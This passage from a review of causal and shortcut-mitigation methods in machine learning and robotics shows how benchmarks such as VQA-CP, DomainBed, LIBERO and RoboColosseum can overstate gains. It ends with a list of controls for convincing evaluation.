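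A policy that brakes when the lamp is lit passes a test on a new split of the same data. If someone rewires the lamp to light only on empty roads, that policy fails, but one tuned to brake when the lamp is off passes, even though it also ignores pedestrians. Testing under an unannounced shift would show that both policies rely on the lamp.

The main families of methods have reached different points on this scale:

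| Methods | Strongest test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search and chosen starting states | Known cue reversed | Large gains when researchers add the previous action to the input |
| Causal imitation with hidden confounders | Known cue reversed | Large gains in simulators with a known disturbance |
| Confounder dictionaries | New split, including new buildings | Gains of a few points, as in GOAT's ablations |
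| Edited training examples | Independent test (RRM only) | Better reward models in two later papers by other groups |
| Invariance penalties | Independent test | No general gain over well-tuned ordinary training |
| Adversarial objectives | Independent test (image classifiers), known cue reversed (robots) | No general gain for classifiers, large gains for robots |
| Counterfactual correction | Independent test (CAG only) | Some help with new instructions, none on average with moved objects |

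### A test that designers could predict

Visual question answering (VQA) shows how knowledge of a test can inflate results. A model has to answer a question about an image, but most questions that begin "Is there a" are answered yes, so the model can often guess without looking. The VQA-CP benchmark breaks this shortcut by rearranging an older dataset, VQA v2. VQA-CP sorts the questions into 65 types by their opening words, groups the examples with the same type and answer, and assigns each group at random to training or testing. An answer that is common for a question type in training is therefore usually rare for that type in the test.

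*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) showed that a method can exploit this reversal. If yes is the right answer to 90% of "Is there a" questions in training but 10% in the test, a program that ignores the image and answers no 90% of the time is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of test cases. On the real benchmark, a program that guessed this way scored 83% on yes-or-no questions, ten points more than the best published method in the comparison.

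| Method | Yes-or-no, VQA-CP test | Other questions, VQA-CP test | Yes-or-no, held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 44.0% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary model, top answer always rejected | 82.4% | 22.3% | 44.1% |
| Guessing from reversed frequencies | 83.3% | 0.0% | 55.4% |

The last column shows how much these tricks reduce performance under the original conditions. Researchers rarely noticed such losses because they usually retrained the model on VQA v2 before measuring its ordinary performance. Yes and no are about equally common answers in VQA v2, so a method that reverses their frequencies has little effect. VQA-CP also had no validation set, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set.

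Teney and colleagues also tried a simple penalty for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random image. The penalty strength with the best overall test score raised test accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4%, above every published method in the comparison, but lowered accuracy on held-out training data from 64.7% to 54.2%. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on the harder "other" questions by two points, with a similar drop on the training distribution. They took this as a sign of some real improvement, which was not visible in the overall score because yes-or-no and number questions dominated it.

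### Gains without the claimed mechanism

A method can also improve a score for a different reason from the one its designers give. Two VQA methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant to the question. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong parts of the image:

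| Parts of the image the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model scored 40.1% without either method, and each figure is the average of five runs. Since random regions work as well as relevant ones, the gain cannot come from directing the model to the relevant parts of the image. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to just 1% of the training examples, gave 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all these versions help by reducing the model's reliance on answers that were common in training. Accuracy fell in every case on the training set and on VQA v2, where the answers common in training are also common in the test data.

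The relevant regions had some effect on where the model looked, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended mainly on a relevant region. Reich and Schultz (2024) partly defend such methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. The image features in these tests often lack the relevant information, so a model cannot learn to use it. They found that the methods can be much more effective once this is corrected. Even so, the earlier gains did not come from better use of the image.

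### Invariance penalties against well-tuned ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) did well on Colored MNIST, its designers' own test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested it more widely with DomainBed, which compares nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons, and they held out each domain in turn. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

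They also compared three ways to choose the settings. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains:

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| One training domain at a time | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

Averaged over the seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point. IRM came out ahead only when the researchers chose settings using examples from the test domain, which a real user would not have. That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%. When they chose settings on the training domains instead, IRM had no advantage even on Colored MNIST, where it scored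 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

Ordinary training also outperformed previously published results on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, varied image augmentation and careful tuning. They note that other methods might improve with the same changes, so their study does not refute the earlier work, but it does show that a new method's lead over a weak baseline may be weak evidence for the method.

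### Several shortcuts at once

DomainBed does not usually identify the shortcuts in its images. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a dataset in which they are known. In Biased MNIST, the digit to recognise correlates with seven other factors, including its colour, its position and the background texture. These correlations disappear at test. The researchers compared seven methods on this dataset, on photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where blond men are rare, and on GQA, a set of questions about images. All methods used the same network on each dataset. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and five of the seven, with every group counting equally:

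| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Extra weight for rare groups | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| IRMv1 | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial removal | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

The first three methods listed after ordinary training need labels for the unwanted factor, but the last two do not. Learning from Failure trains a second network to exaggerate shortcuts and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong, while spectral decoupling penalises large outputs. No method did best on every test. On Biased MNIST, the methods that used labels did worse than ordinary training even when they had labels for all seven factors. When they had labels for only one factor, they generally relied more on the unlabelled ones.

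Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found a similar problem in language tasks, where training against a known shortcut can increase a model's reliance on a hidden one. A robot policy trained to ignore the viewpoint could likewise start relying on the lighting, and a test that swaps only the viewpoints would not detect it.

Results also depended on the tuning data. Shrestha and colleagues tuned the methods on validation sets that ranged from mostly rare groups to an exaggerated version of the training imbalance. On CelebA, accuracy for blond men varied most for the three methods that had benefited from labels. It varied least for IRMv1 and adversarial removal, but neither improved on ordinary training. The CelebA and GQA results come from single training runs, so small differences there mean little.

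### Do causal features transfer better?

A simpler version of the causal claim, which needs no special training method, is that a model given only the causes of an outcome should transfer better than one given every available feature. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was a table covering several domains, such as different states or groups of people.

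To decide which features were causes, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. One task was to predict whether a person has diabetes, with domains defined by race. They classified its 25 features as follows:

- Four are causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Each almost certainly affects the risk of diabetes, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
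- Seventeen are arguably causal. These are the four above and others such as obesity, diet and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change because of it.
- Six are anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes. They include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance.

They then trained a range of models on each set of features. They tuned each method for 50 rounds on each set, using only validation data from the training domains.

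In all 16 tasks, the best model using all the features was more accurate than the best model using only the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. Its accuracy also dropped no more from familiar to new domains, allowing for error bars. Models using the arguably causal features did better than those using only the causal ones, and adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods, which could run on eight of the tasks, generally did no better than ordinary models limited to causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data either failed to run or chose feature sets that did no better. Moving single features from one group to another did not change the conclusions.

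These results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees only the best possible worst case. A model based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the other features can change by any amount and the process that produces the outcome stays the same. Nastl and Hardt argue that real tabular data rarely meet these conditions, because most changes are milder than the worst case and some causes are missing. The causal sets also discarded a lot of information. The set for predicting deaths in hospital kept 5 of 7,491 features.

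### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features classified as causal often had unstable relationships with the outcome. They re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. Some of the largest changes were for features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race for predicting income, while the relationships for many other features barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or hidden confounders affected these relationships, and in both cases the theory's conditions did not hold.

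They also ran a simulation in which one feature has a stable relationship with the outcome and the others may change. A simplified version shows how large the change has to be. Let

y = x + s · r + noise

where x, r and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, s = 1, so a model with both features learns to add them. If s changes at test, the mean squared errors are:

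| s at test | Model with x only | Model with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Leaving out r helps only if its relationship with y loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues call the features in r non-causal, but their equation makes them inputs to y, so the simulation actually compares stable features with unstable ones. This supports their broader point that a feature can be an effect of the outcome and still predict it reliably, as symptoms do for an illness.

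Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer another explanation, which is that hidden confounders differ between environments. State policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Extra features then help because they carry information about the hidden variable, even if they do not affect the outcome. The researchers trained models on eight tables with Nastl and Hardt's sets of features. Accuracy in new domains was:

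| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the first two methods, nearly all of the benefit came from expanding the strictest feature set, and the neural network did slightly better without the remaining features. This suggests that the strict selection left out important causes. These figures average five random settings without tuning, so they are weaker evidence than Nastl and Hardt's of how well each method can perform.

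Reddy and colleagues present their measurements of shift as evidence of hidden confounding, but the measurements are inconsistent. The information that the features and the outcome together carry about the environment can be calculated by starting with either one and adding what the other contributes, and the total must be the same. For hospital readmission, their estimates add up to 2.13 in one order and 0.18 in the other. Their main theorem also combines two inequalities that can both hold only if each is an equality, in which case knowing the environment makes the features neither more nor less informative about the outcome. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation, but these calculations do not establish it.

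Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues presented the version titled *When Shifts Happen* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It keeps the same explanation and recommends predictors specific to each value of the confounder. In its new comparison, an ordinary neural network reached 80.9% outside the training distribution, while IRM reached 65.5%.

### From tables to policies

A policy's actions can remove a correlation completely, as with the brake lamp, whereas predicting someone's income does not change their place of birth. Complete removal corresponds to s = 0 in the simulation, well past the point where leaving the feature out starts to help. The results from tabular data are therefore weak evidence against hiding traces of a policy's own actions from it.

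The study's results bear more directly on backgrounds, lighting and room types, which a policy does not usually control. A kitchen background is useful to a robot as long as cups are mostly in kitchens, so removing it discards useful information. Whether removing it helps overall depends on how much the robot's surroundings will change, which a causal graph does not specify. The study is also evidence against assuming that a plausible list of causes is a safe choice of inputs, since lists carefully chosen by experts reduced accuracy in every task.

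### What robot benchmarks measure

Robot researchers have relied heavily on the LIBERO benchmark. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They trained a small network (90 million parameters) without a language encoder or pretraining on robot data. Since LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed list, they gave the network a task number instead of the text. It succeeded in 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% of trials in the four suites, within one point of the best published result in the first three. Even LIBERO-Goal, where the starting scene does not reveal the task, can therefore be solved without reading the instruction. On RoboCasa, the same kind of network reached only 18.8%, while the best policy reached 79.2%.

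Many of the reported improvements on LIBERO are also too small to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of claims to a new best result could be proven significant from the published averages. The rest may be real, but readers cannot tell from an average whether two policies failed in the same trials. Suppose one policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials and another in 490 of the same trials. If the second fails only where the first also failed, it is better in five trials and worse in none, and a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.03. If their failures never coincide, it is better in 15 and worse in 10, and p = 0.21. CofactVLA's small gain on LIBERO is hard to interpret for the same reason.

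Their other tests show that testing on a new split can reveal little. Drawing new starting positions from LIBERO's own generator changed the success rates of three policies by less than a point. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the blocks can start anywhere within a range during training but always start in the same places at test. When the researchers varied those places within the training range, the X-VLA policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five.

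LIBERO-Plus makes larger changes. Under the protocol that *CogACT2* describes, policies train on ordinary LIBERO and never on the altered scenes. People who designed policies before the benchmark appeared in 2025 did not know about these changes in advance. Designers can now compare versions of a new method on LIBERO-Plus, and after enough comparisons it becomes a known test, as VQA-CP did.

### Independent tests on real robots

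Larger tests by people who did not design the policies began in 2025. *RoboArena* (2025) collected more than 600 pairwise comparisons of general-purpose robot policies. Evaluators at different institutions chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, between September 17 and October 28, 2026. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on four kinds of robot. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any of the six task categories. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

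A separate track gave each VLA 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. With these, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on one robot arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. The tasks differ between the tracks, so the gap in success rates does not measure the effect of new surroundings alone. Policy rankings without these demonstrations poorly predicted the rankings with them, and rankings also differed between robots. A policy's gain on one arm may therefore not transfer to another.

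None of the eight systems included the causal corrections described in earlier sections. Independent simulation tests also leave them out. *DeepInsight II* (2026) reruns released policies from five general-purpose families on LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and other benchmarks. The best evidence on how a causal correction handles an unannounced shift is still a test of CAG by a team with a competing method, and CofactVLA's large gains on a real arm were measured by its own team.

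There appears to be no published evidence from deployed cars or robots. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several driving methods that address causal confusion. For example, ChauffeurNet randomly hides the car's past motion during training, and RAD uses reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. The paper does not report that any of these methods made a car in everyday use more reliable. Companies may use such methods without publishing the results, in which case outsiders cannot tell how much the methods contribute.

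### Would more data or a larger model do as well?

Broader data and larger pretrained models are the main alternatives to causal training, and both can produce similar gains. In DomainBed, a larger network and more varied images helped ordinary training outperform specialised methods. In the robot experiments, two demonstrations of a new task helped π0.5 more than CAG did, and an ordinary π0.5 outscored CofactVLA on LIBERO-Plus.

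The source of the training data can matter more than its amount or the size of the model. Most policies tested in SimplerEnv train on recordings of real robots. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, on 120 demonstrations recorded in the simulator under conditions close to those of the test. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad pretraining. A causal method that generates images or demonstrations may also gain by bringing the training data closer to the test conditions.

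General-purpose models are another strong baseline. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with VLAs in 901 of their paired trials. The general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led their VLA opponents by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. These models were competitive without task-specific fine-tuning but failed most of the tasks, so scale has not solved the problem either. No one has yet tested whether a causal method still improves the strongest of these policies, or whether spending the same money on varied demonstrations would achieve more.

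### What a convincing test needs

These audits suggest several controls, none of which requires a new theory:

- The baseline gets as much tuning as the new method, and neither uses data from the test conditions. IRM's lead on Colored MNIST disappeared under this rule.
- Researchers train each version several times with different random seeds. One of three π0.5 runs kept its shortcut after task scrubbing, which a single run could easily have missed.
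- Someone other than the designers chooses the shift and keeps it secret until training is over. The same trained policy also runs under the original conditions, to reveal any loss there.
- The baseline has the same size, pretraining and data. A dummy version of the causal component, such as a random dictionary or random image regions, shows whether its content matters.

Many of the real-robot comparisons in earlier sections used between 10 and 100 runs, which is enough to detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 385 independent runs of each policy.

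RoboColosseum could provide several of these controls. Its evaluators choose the tasks themselves and do not know which policy they are running. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. To test a causal method this way, its designers would have to submit two policies that differ only in the causal component.
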